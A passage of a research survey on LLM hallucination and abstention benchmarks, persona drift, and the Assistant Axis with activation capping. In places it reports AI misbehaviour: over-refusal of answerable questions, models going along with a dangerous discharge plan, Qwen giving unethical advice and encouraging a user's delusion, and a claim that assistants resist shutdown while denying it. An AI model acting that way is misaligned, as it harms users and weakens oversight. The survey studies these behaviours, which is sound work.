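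The question set changed between the two test dates. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the comparison probably understates the progress. There is little sign that models have just learned the published questions, which make up about a tenth of the original set. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

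Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon scored at most 64. Given its hallucination rate, it therefore got at most about 65% of the questions right. If it got 60% right, it would have been wrong on only 1.6% of all questions, for a net score of about 58, well behind Fable's 67. But if each wrong answer subtracted three points, as it would at a confidence threshold of 0.75, Carbon would score about 55 and Fable 43. A lawyer who can't check every citation might reasonably prefer Carbon, while someone looking for leads to follow up might prefer Fable.

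A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters but the third-lowest rate, at 8%. General ability was also a poor guide to net scores when the benchmark launched. The older Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than newer, more capable models such as Kimi K2 Thinking because it guessed less.

### Medical questions with the right option removed

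Factual tests such as *AA-Omniscience* measure whether a model abstains when it lacks the answer, but not whether it notices that a question is flawed. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* by deleting the correct option from 250 multiple-choice questions in the style of American medical licensing exams and from 245 questions from African medical schools. They mixed these with a similar number of intact questions and told five models to choose the best answer or abstain if none was appropriate.

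They also used 861 health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench and 191 adversarial requests that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers. In a second run, they instructed the models to be cautious, which for the multiple-choice questions meant abstaining unless they were highly confident that an option was clearly correct. The table gives the share of cases in which each model answered when it should have held back, without and with that instruction.

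| Model | US exam, right option removed | Health conversations | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

Results on the African questions were very similar, ranging from 53% to 82% before the cautious instruction was added. The instruction helped every model on every test. Grok 3 improved most on the altered exam questions but also got fewer of the intact ones right. The other four models' scores on the intact questions fell by an average of only one percentage point.

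Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five models on the exam questions and the best on the adversarial requests, so a single ranking of models by how well they abstain would be misleading. The two tests don't measure quite the same thing. In one adversarial request, a five-year-old had classic signs of appendicitis, and the user wanted notes to discharge the child with oral antibiotics. Gemini refused, while the other four went along with the plan. The right response there depends more on rejecting a dangerous instruction than on admitting ignorance.

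The exam results may also overstate how often models fail to admit that they do not know. Medical exams often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, so when the correct option is removed, one of the remaining options may still be the best available. That gives a model trained on exam questions some reason to pick it, although the prompt explicitly allowed models to abstain.

In the health conversations, models did much better when a danger was obvious. When details were missing, they responded without enough caution in 5% to 36% of cases that might be urgent, and answered without asking for more information in 73% to 96% of cases where nothing sounded dangerous. When a patient mentioned recurrent hand tremors, for example, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice before recommending follow-up. Many patients would find such an answer useful, so the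 high figures partly reflect a strict rule. The original instruction also asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which does little to encourage clarifying questions.

### Flawed source material

Many assistants search for documents and answer from them, so they also need to notice when the documents don't support an answer. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) started with 100 questions that all the leading models they tested could answer from a supplied passage, then used language models to introduce flaws. For example, they changed "the East India Company" to "the company" in a question and added a sentence about its Dutch rival to the passage. A second set used several documents per question, and the two sets together contained about 3,100 altered questions.

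Their main score counts an abstention only if the model also gives the right reason for it. By that standard, the best result was 73.0% with one passage, from Claude Sonnet 4, and 47.4% with several documents, from DeepSeek R1. The requirement makes a large difference, as the averages across models show:

| Flaw | Abstained, one passage | Right reason, one passage | Abstained, several documents | Right reason, several documents |
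|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50% | 31% | 68% | 38% |
| Contradiction | 88% | 83% | 56% | 42% |
| Missing information | 89% | 88% | 43% | 29% |
| False premise | 96% | 53% | 88% | 53% |
| Wrong level of detail | 94% | 8% | 47% | 3% |
| Request for an opinion | 91% | 50% | 67% | 26% |
| Harmless flaw, should answer | 34% | – | 46% | – |

With one passage, models noticed most flaws but often misnamed them. When the passage had the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries for a question about a city's average income, models usually labelled the flaw "missing information". That label seems fair, so the strict score understates how well they did. The results with several documents are more worrying, because models answered more than half of the questions whose key information was missing, perhaps because the other documents contained something that looked like an answer.

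Models also abstained on 34% to 46% of the questions in the last row, whose flaws were too slight to prevent an answer. GPT-4o is an extreme case, and would look excellent if judged only on the questions that called for abstaining. With one passage, it abstained on all but 4.3% of those, but also on over 60% of the questions it should have answered.

Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, like those in *AbstentionBench*. The two studies agree that larger models don't reliably abstain better, but they differ on the effect of reasoning. When Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 extra tokens to think, its score changed by less than one percentage point. Longer reasoning may do less harm when the evidence is in front of the model, or when the prompt lists the possible reasons for abstaining, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

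### Chatbots in everyday use

The tests so far use fixed prompts, and most of them are harder than ordinary conversation. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked by hand the replies to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They assessed accuracy, consistency and whether a chatbot expressed uncertainty or recognised that its information might be out of date.

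Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects. Most failures were answers that lacked a necessary warning. Chatbots sometimes gave an old policy or figure as current. Several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had different ones. A good reply would have mentioned the difference or asked where the user lived.

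Full Fact's 22 questions are too few to show how often chatbots fail in general, but repeating them daily revealed changes in the answers that a single test would miss. Someone who asks once can't tell that the same chatbot might have answered differently the day before.

### Can another model judge abstention?

Most of these studies rely on a language model to mark the replies, since people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. In *AbstentionBench*, the judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it was equally likely to be wrong about abstentions and answers, a true recall of $r$ would appear as

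$$0.88r+0.12(1-r)=0.12+0.76r$$

If the judge mislabelled 12% of answers, spread evenly, a model that abstained 90% of the time would score about 80%, and one that abstained 10% of the time would score about 20%. Such errors make models look more alike than they are. They can't create a drop like the one after reasoning training unless the judge makes different mistakes with reasoning models. The errors can't have been spread evenly, though, because a judge that wrongly labelled 12% of answers as abstentions would not have reported the near-zero recall on MediQ.

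Handler and colleagues had both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge the open-ended replies, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. This compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The two judges' kappa was 0.685, which means they agreed on about 84% of replies if chance alone would produce 50% agreement. This is fairly good, but both judges were also among the models tested, and the main results use GPT-5.4's verdicts. GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rate in the health conversations. Bias towards itself can't fully explain the results, since its verdicts placed Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of it on the adversarial requests.

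Muhamed and colleagues found that models agreed much less when checking whether an altered question was a fair test. Kappa was as low as 0.061 for some pairs, barely better than chance. In one comparison, models approved 91.0% of their own questions but only 82.1% of those written by other models, although Claude Sonnet 4 was stricter with itself than the others were. The researchers therefore kept a question only if all four models approved it. A human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample from the first set and 88.3% from the second, so some faulty questions remained.

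Judging whether a reply is an abstention seems easier than judging whether a question is fair. Short factual answers are easier still to judge, because the grader can compare them with a correct answer. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson and colleagues tried several graders and chose the one whose marks were closest to human marks. Small differences between models are less reliable in the open-ended tests than in *AA-Omniscience*.

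### How long the findings last

Much of the research on abstention concerns models that few people still use. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) analyzed 1,845 published evaluations and found that the typical model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. Of the evaluations published in 2026, 69% tested a model at least a year old.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured what happens to such results. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, then fitted a trend to each effect. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. By that standard, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had grown stronger. These are the ones that bear most directly on fabrication and how researchers measure it:

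| Older finding | Status by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models make up references | Expired |
| Models miscount the letters in a word | Expired |
| Models abandon a correct answer when challenged | Expired |
| Models fabricate more in specialised fields | Weakened |
| Models invent names of software packages | Weakened |
| Models used as judges prefer longer answers | Weakened |
| Models used as judges prefer their own output | Strengthened |

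The most striking change is in references. In a 2023 study, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely fabricated references. The warning that chatbots make up their sources is now out of date for the best models, though some other models still do this.

Fabrication has persisted longer on specialised subjects than on others, which is consistent with the *AA-Omniscience* results. Judge models increasingly prefer their own output, which is a problem for studies in which a model grades itself and a reason to use a judge from a different developer.

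Widely cited failures may fade faster than most, because developers know about them and have a strong reason to fix them. Findings about obscure questions or subtle errors could last longer than this sample suggests. A finding labelled "expired" can still be true of individual models, since the label depends on the overall trend.

*AbstentionBench* found that models often answer when they shouldn't, and this was still true of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the medical tests, which ended in April 2026. Its claims about size and reasoning have less support. The *RefusalBench* results support its claim about size, but they come from models nearly as old, and they show no harm from longer reasoning. Until someone repeats those comparisons on current models, the 24% drop is best treated as applying only to two reasoning models from early 2025.

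## Keeping an assigned persona consistent over a conversation

Most of the tests described so far concern facts about the world, which a model either learned or didn't. When a model plays a character, many facts about the character don't exist until the model makes them up. It then has to stay consistent with them, and with the developer's description, for the rest of the conversation.

### Two ways to assign a persona

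Developers usually assign a persona by describing it in the system prompt. This leaves the network unchanged, so the model must process the description again for every reply. The alternative is to fine-tune the model on examples of how the character talks.

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, compared fine-tuning with prompting. They turned public Zoom recordings of a court, a school board and a district council into transcripts labelled by speaker, then simulated meetings with models fine-tuned on the transcripts and with models given only a written profile and sample remarks. The fine-tuned models resembled the officials more closely. A classifier attributed 28–30% of the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B's lines to the right official, against 18–20% for the prompted version.

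Fine-tuning did not clearly make the personas steadier. Between the first and last tenths of a simulation, this share changed by 3–5 percentage points for the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B and by 14–18 points for the prompted one. With Llama, the prompted version was steadier, changing by 1–4 points, compared with 3–9 for the fine-tuned version.

### What a short profile leaves out

Suppose a system prompt reads "You are Ilse Torvand, a botanist. You studied at Lund and dislike travelling." If a user asks whether she has any brothers or sisters, the model has to invent an answer. Suppose it gives her a sister with probability 0.5, a brother with probability 0.3 and no siblings with probability 0.2. The chance that two separate conversations agree is

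$$0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38$$

A user who starts again will therefore find a different family 62% of the time.

Within one conversation, the model can use its earlier answer as long as the software still includes it in the model's input. The simulations in *Point of Order* kept only the latest 1,024 tokens. Even when the answer is still included, the model has to connect it with later questions. If the user asks who kept Torvand company as a child, "Nobody, I was an only child" fits the profile but contradicts the earlier answer about a sister.

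The text that follows the profile also influences the model's replies. The profile is about 20 tokens long, so after 4,000 tokens of conversation it makes up only half a percent of the text. The rest may be in a different style or about subjects unrelated to botany.

### Persona-Chat and contradiction detection

The first neural chatbots had no profile. They learned from conversations between many people, so a likely answer to one question could contradict a likely answer to the next. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016), Jiwei Li and colleagues gave the example of a chatbot that said it lived in Los Angeles, then said Madrid when the question was reworded.

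For Persona-Chat (2018), Zhang, Dinan and colleagues gave pairs of crowdworkers short profiles and asked them to get to know each other in character. This produced more than 10,000 conversations for training and testing chatbots. Welleck and colleagues then used sentences from Persona-Chat to build Dialogue NLI (natural language inference), a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier trained on these pairs could move contradictory replies down a chatbot's list of candidates. But the classifier compared only two sentences at a time, so it could miss a contradiction that depended on several lines, or a gradual change of manner.

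### Drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots keep following a system prompt. Two copies of a model talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French." The 100 instructions included characters to play, facts to remember, languages and answer formats, so the results cover more than personas.

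To measure drift at a given round, the researchers replaced the other chatbot's message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program. For the French instruction, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 both drifted significantly within the eight rounds, and LLaMA2 began to follow the other chatbot's instruction.

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is fading attention to the prompt. For each new token, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens so far. In one head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, the share $\pi$ that went to the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Spreading attention evenly over a growing text would not produce this pattern, because the share would then fall with every token, no matter who wrote it. An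 explanation comes from a mathematical analysis of a simplified network, in which the model's own tokens stay in a narrow region of its internal space, near those of the prompt, while another speaker's tokens can widen that region.

Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the weight on everything else to match. If $\alpha_i$ is the original weight on token $i$, the new weight is

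$$\alpha_i'=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the system prompt}\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the prompt has 4% of the attention and $k$ is 0.5, split-softmax raises its share to 20%. A smaller $k$ makes the model follow the prompt more closely but lowers its accuracy on exam questions. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages did. Split-softmax worked better in earlier rounds and repetition in later ones. Repetition takes up space in the conversation, while split-softmax requires access to the network's internals.

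The evidence that fading attention causes drift is weaker than the evidence that drift occurs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that the two occur together. The success of split-softmax doesn't prove that fading attention is the cause, since giving the prompt more weight could help whatever the cause of the drift.

### Drift in newer models

Newer models still drift from an assigned persona, but they can often describe it accurately while drifting. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play people with different levels of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). At three points in an 18-turn conversation, each model filled in a symptom questionnaire in character, and three of the seven models scored the symptoms in its replies. Both scores were on a scale from 0 to 36.

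For the persona with strong symptoms, the questionnaire score rose by 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18, while the raters' score fell by 3.5. The fall ranged from 1.6 points for Claude to 5.5 for GPT 5.1. The raters' judgments seem sound because they agreed closely with those of five psychologists on a sample of 20 texts. The models could evidently still use the persona description when answering the questionnaire, so they hadn't lost access to the prompt.

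Some of the apparent fading may come from the conversation itself, because a character can't show trouble concentrating in class if nobody mentions school. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), scripted questions that kept returning to lessons, group work and homework reduced drift by up to 97% compared with open conversation. The experiment can't establish whether the questions reminded the models of their persona or just gave them more chances to show it.

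Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested reminders on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models with openly available weights. Each model simulated a student with ADHD talking to a friend for 28 turns. Four models rated the student's symptoms every four turns, on a scale from 0 to 54. Reminders came either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved far enough from its starting value.

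| Reminder | When | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| "Remember your persona", in two sentences | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| "Remember your persona", in two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description again | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description again | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
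| Instruction written for the behaviour that had changed | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period when reminders could have an effect. Most of the fall from 26.6 to 18.9 in the last row came before that period. Reminders given only after drift appeared worked no better overall than reminders on a fixed schedule, so the content of the reminder mattered more than its timing.

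The 87% probably overstates how well the tailored instructions preserved the persona as a whole. The model that wrote them was told which of the 18 symptoms on the rating scale had changed, and the final score was the total for the same 18. The method may do less for parts of a persona that the scale doesn't cover.

Assigned personas aren't the only ones affected, since *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that the default assistant character also drifts in long coding sessions.

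### Measuring consistency

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, define three measures, all of which use a language model as a judge. The judge's verdict $J(x,y)$ is 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they aren't. For a profile $P$ and a character's lines $r_1,\dots,r_T$, the first two measures are

$$C_{\text{prompt-to-line}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t),\qquad C_{\text{line-to-line}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t}J(r_i,r_t)$$

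Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that agree with the profile. Line-to-line consistency is the share, from the second line on, that agree with every earlier line. Because of the minimum, a single contradiction is enough to give a line a score of zero. Suppose the model playing Torvand produces these four lines:

| Line | Agrees with the profile? | Agrees with all earlier lines? |
|---|---|---|
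| "I spent the morning sorting mosses." | Yes | – |
| "My sister Karin is a nurse." | Yes | Yes |
| "As an only child, I read a great deal." | Yes | No |
| "I'd love to spend next year travelling." | No | Yes |

Prompt-to-line consistency is 3/4, or 0.75, and line-to-line consistency is 2/3, or about 0.67. Each measure misses the error that the other catches.

The remaining measure uses $K$ fixed questions about the profile. After each line, a model answers them from the conversation so far, and the judge compares each answer $\hat a_{t,k}$ with the answer $a_k$ that the profile gives:

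$$C_{\text{Q\&A}}=\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(a_k,\hat a_{t,k})$$

Asking about Torvand's profession, university and attitude to travel for each of the four lines gives 12 answers. If only the last answer about travel is wrong, the score is 11/12, or about 0.92. The sister doesn't affect the score because the profile supplies no question about her.

These measures can disagree widely on real conversations. When Gemma 2 2B played a student with a particular learning style, it scored 0.93 for line-to-line consistency but only 0.51 for prompt-to-line, meaning that its lines mostly agreed with each other but departed from its description. A high prompt-to-line score can be misleading too, because a line such as "That's interesting" fits any profile without showing any character. Fixed questions can miss a change in behaviour, as the ADHD questionnaires did, and none of the measures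 is designed to check whether a character knows more than it should.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measure drift without a judge. They ask a model in character about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation starts, then repeat the same questions later. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $E(A^{(0)})$ is the list for the original answer and $E(A^{(t)})$ the list for the answer at turn $t$, then

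$$\mathrm{Drift}^{(t)}=1-\cos\bigl(E(A^{(0)}),E(A^{(t)})\bigr)$$

Drift is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. It takes little computation, but it measures difference rather than contradiction. "I have a sister" and "I have no sister" may have low drift because they share a subject and most of their words, while a harmless change of emphasis may count as drift. If the original answer already departed from the profile, repeating the mistake also keeps drift low.

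Luo and Laban used it to test a change in how software stores a conversation between two models. The software records who wrote each message, then replaces the usual role labels with "self" or "partner" for whichever model is about to reply. This reduced average drift by 0.008 to 0.042 in eight of nine comparisons, and the ninth showed no reliable change. It had a much larger effect on echoing, in which a model adopts its partner's role. Human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the usual labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels. Some failures that look like a weak persona may therefore come from confusion about who wrote what. This confusion is probably less of a problem when a person is talking to a single chatbot, the situation the usual labels describe.

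### Training for consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues also used prompt-to-line consistency as a reward to train Llama 3.1 8B. Llama played a student, a therapy patient or a partner in casual conversation, while another model played the teacher, the therapist or the other partner. After each line Llama wrote, a judge model scored how well the line agreed with Llama's profile. The training is called multi-turn because Llama writes each line in response to the whole conversation so far.

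The table gives the untrained Llama model's scores in the main survey of models and the improvement after training.

| Role | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Fixed questions | Relative rise in prompt-to-line after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 20.6% |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 37.6% |
| Casual conversation | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 58.5% |

If training started from exactly these scores, it raised them to about 0.99, 0.90 and 0.98. The trained model also did better than models trained on example conversations or with an offline method that learns from good and bad replies. Its consistency stayed high in longer conversations.

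However, the test used the same measure as the reward, so the model may partly have learned to score well with the judge. Human ratings supported the improvement, but they covered only ten of the trained model's conversations. The judge seems reasonable for this measure, since it agreed with human ratings 75% of the time on casual conversation and about 90% on the other two roles. On fixed questions about casual conversation, it agreed only 50% of the time, which would make that measure a poor reward.

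A more basic problem is that a persona can change for good reasons. Abdulhai and colleagues wanted to prevent failures such as a depressed patient becoming cheerful after a few turns. But a patient who improves a little over a long course of therapy is more realistic than one who never does, and the reward could penalise this gradual improvement too. They acknowledge that their method may punish justified changes.

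### Ambiguity and social pressure

PERSIST, a benchmark from September 2026, tries to separate justified changes to a persona from unjustified ones. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona" to mean the assistant's understanding of the user's preferences, so the benchmark doesn't test characters that a model plays. The problem is similar, though, because the model has to decide which later remarks should change an established description.

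Each of the 1,200 test conversations has about 13 turns and three phases. Suppose a user wants help planning meals:

1. In the anchoring phase, the user states a lasting preference, such as being vegetarian.
2. In the fluctuation phase, the user drops ambiguous or passing hints, such as a remark that a neighbour's steak smelled good.
3. In the confrontation phase, the conversation puts pressure on the preference, for example by claiming that everyone else in the family has agreed on steak.

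The pressure takes six forms: appeals to authority, conformity, emotion, urgency, a favour owed and a personal relationship. A good reply keeps the established preference, or asks about it if the evidence is unclear. Changing the preference is also acceptable when the user has clearly had a lasting change of mind.

Zhang and colleagues built a system, CORE, that sorts each new piece of evidence into one of three groups: adopt it, leave it open or ignore it. They compared it with RLPA, the strongest of the earlier methods they tested on the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

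| Measure on PERSIST | RLPA | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that preserved the stated preference under pressure | 71.9% | 80.8% |
| Replies that avoided giving in to unsupported pressure | 66.1% | 76.4% |

Even the better system gave in on nearly a quarter of the turns where it should have resisted. These results come from a small model, so they don't show how often leading assistants would give in.

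A system that never updated anything could do well on both measures, so Zhang and colleagues tested real changes of preference separately. CORE adopted an explicit, lasting change at once and a tentative one only after the user confirmed it. It wrongly adopted unsupported evidence 20.9% of the time when the pressure came before any preference was established, compared with 11.6% when it came afterwards.

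A similar test for assigned characters would need to include events that ought to change them. If a user merely insists that Torvand loves travelling, the model should keep to its profile. But if Torvand has just enjoyed a long journey in the story, having her change her mind may be good writing, though prompt-to-line consistency would count it as an error.

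## Why the default assistant character drifts

The default assistant character can drift even without a system prompt. Fading attention to the prompt can't explain this, so researchers have looked for the cause in how training forms the character.

### One character among many

In *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that developers began with only a thin sketch of the assistant and that models filled in the rest. A model that invents a sister for Torvand fills a gap in the same way. The first assistants had no earlier AI assistants to imitate in their pretraining text, but later ones could draw on what people had since written about chatbots.

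Marks and colleagues develop a similar idea, the persona selection model. On this account, a base model can produce many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what the Assistant is like, so one can predict an example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that question.

Some of their evidence comes from odd replies. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would. They also cite Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to reply as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin's replies.

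Other evidence suggests that training does more than select a character. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's unfinished message. The user promised to give it a probability problem if a coin landed heads and to ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The user was the speaker in that message, so the Assistant's preferences had apparently spread to text in someone else's voice. Marks and colleagues accept that this counts against the view that a trained assistant is still purely a predictor of text.

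Marks and colleagues are reluctant to count strange mistakes against their account of the assistant as a character the network portrays. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered no and then corrected itself. Few people would do this, but Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was portraying a knowledgeable character badly. That may be right, but it makes the account hard to disprove, because one can blame a poor portrayal for any behaviour unlike a person's. They say they are unsure how complete the account is.

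A reader replying to *the void* points out that assistants sometimes resist being shut down, yet say when asked that they wouldn't. The character a model describes may therefore differ from the one that best predicts its behaviour.

### Locating the assistant inside a network

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the activations of three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They proceeded as follows:

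1. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question asked for the character's view of people who take credit for others' work.
3. Another model judged how fully each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that weren't.
4. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a role's remaining answers, usually in the middle layer. The result was one list of numbers, or vector, for the role.
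5. They did the same for 1,200 answers from the model with no role assigned.
6. They took this default vector and subtracted the average vector of the roles that the model had fully adopted.

The difference is the Assistant Axis. If $\bar h_0$ is the default vector and $\bar h_1,\dots,\bar h_R$ are the role vectors, the axis $v$ and the projection of a reply with average activations $h$ are

$$v=\bar h_0-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r,\qquad \text{projection}=\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

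A higher projection means the reply lies nearer the assistant end. For example, if a toy network had only two activations, with a default vector of (4, 1) and roles that average (1, 1), the axis would point along the first activation. A reply whose activations average (2.5, 3) would have a projection of 2.5, halfway between the roles' 1 and the assistant's 4.

The axis resembles the direction found by principal component analysis, which identifies where a set of vectors varies most. When Lu and colleagues applied this analysis to the roles alone, the main direction in all three models ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end. Since this analysis didn't use the default answers, the axis is unlikely to be just a by-product of the subtraction.

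Pushing a model's activations along the axis also changes the identity it presents. When asked where it came from while acting as an economist, Qwen replied that a lab at Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it changed persona and made up a birthplace, São Paulo.

Pushing two base models towards the assistant end of the same direction made them more likely to complete phrases such as "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant, and less likely to complete them with a religious purpose. This fits the view that the assistant draws largely on helpful human characters from the pretraining text.

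### Which conversations move the model

Lu and colleagues tracked the character through conversations in which another model played the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, and gave the tested model no system prompt. They averaged its activations over each reply and projected the average onto the axis.

Coding and writing conversations stayed near the assistant end. Conversations about emotional troubles and about the nature of AI moved well away from it, in all three models and with each of three different models playing the user. These kinds of message had the clearest effects:

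| Position of the next reply | Kind of message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near the assistant end | Limited task | A request for a checklist |
| Near the assistant end | Editing | A complaint that a draft has too many buzzwords |
| Near the assistant end | Practical question | How to set a threshold in a software test |
| Far from it | Demand for self-reflection | An accusation that the model is still hedging |
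| Far from it | Question about inner experience | What the air tastes like "when the tokens run out" |
| Far from it | Request for a particular voice | A plea for rougher, more ironic writing |
| Far from it | Emotional disclosure | An account of shaking hands in a pottery class |

Where a reply fell on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message rather than on a gradual build-up over the conversation. Lu and colleagues found that the meaning of that message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The conversation's history still matters indirectly, because it shapes what the user writes next.

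A model that has left its usual character can return to it. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. A series of ordinary how-to questions then brought it back to the assistant's range. When it was next asked for help with a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated trials.

The result for coding may not hold in long sessions. *ContextEcho* copied real programming sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long, at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A model that would normally say it has no preference might answer "Python". A judge scored how assistant-like the replies were on a scale from 0 to 3. In 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.3 points lower than after meaningless filler of the same length. The change often appeared by the first point tested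 and didn't grow steadily afterwards.

These results needn't conflict. Lu and colleagues measured activations in short conversations that stayed on the task, whereas *ContextEcho* measured wording after the subject had changed. *ContextEcho* also covered leading commercial models, so it is better evidence that their default character can drift. But it didn't measure activations, so it leaves open whether those models have an Assistant Axis.

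Leaving the assistant end can have worse effects than naming a favourite language. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The farther the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but dem​on roles gave more harmful answers.

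### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues then tried to hold models near their default character with activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a chosen value $\tau$. With $v$ scaled to length 1, the new activations are

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

In the toy network with $\tau=3$, activations of (2.5, 3) fall short by 0.5, so capping moves them to (3, 3). It leaves activations of (3.5, 3) unchanged. The best settings capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, at every token.

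Capping cut harmful replies to prompts designed to change the model's persona by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly. Capping may harm these abilities more than the scores suggest, because other settings did lower the scores and the researchers used these same tests to choose the best setting. None of the tests covered fiction or role-play, where leaving the assistant character is often what the user wants. They also didn't measure whether capping makes a model more likely to admit ignorance.

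Capping also helped in longer conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real." When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen hedged and no longer encouraged the delusion.

All three models were open, none was a frontier model, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off. Lu and colleagues say the work needs to be repeated on frontier and reasoning models. Capping needs access to a model's activations, so users of a closed model can't apply it themselves.

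### When models talk to each other

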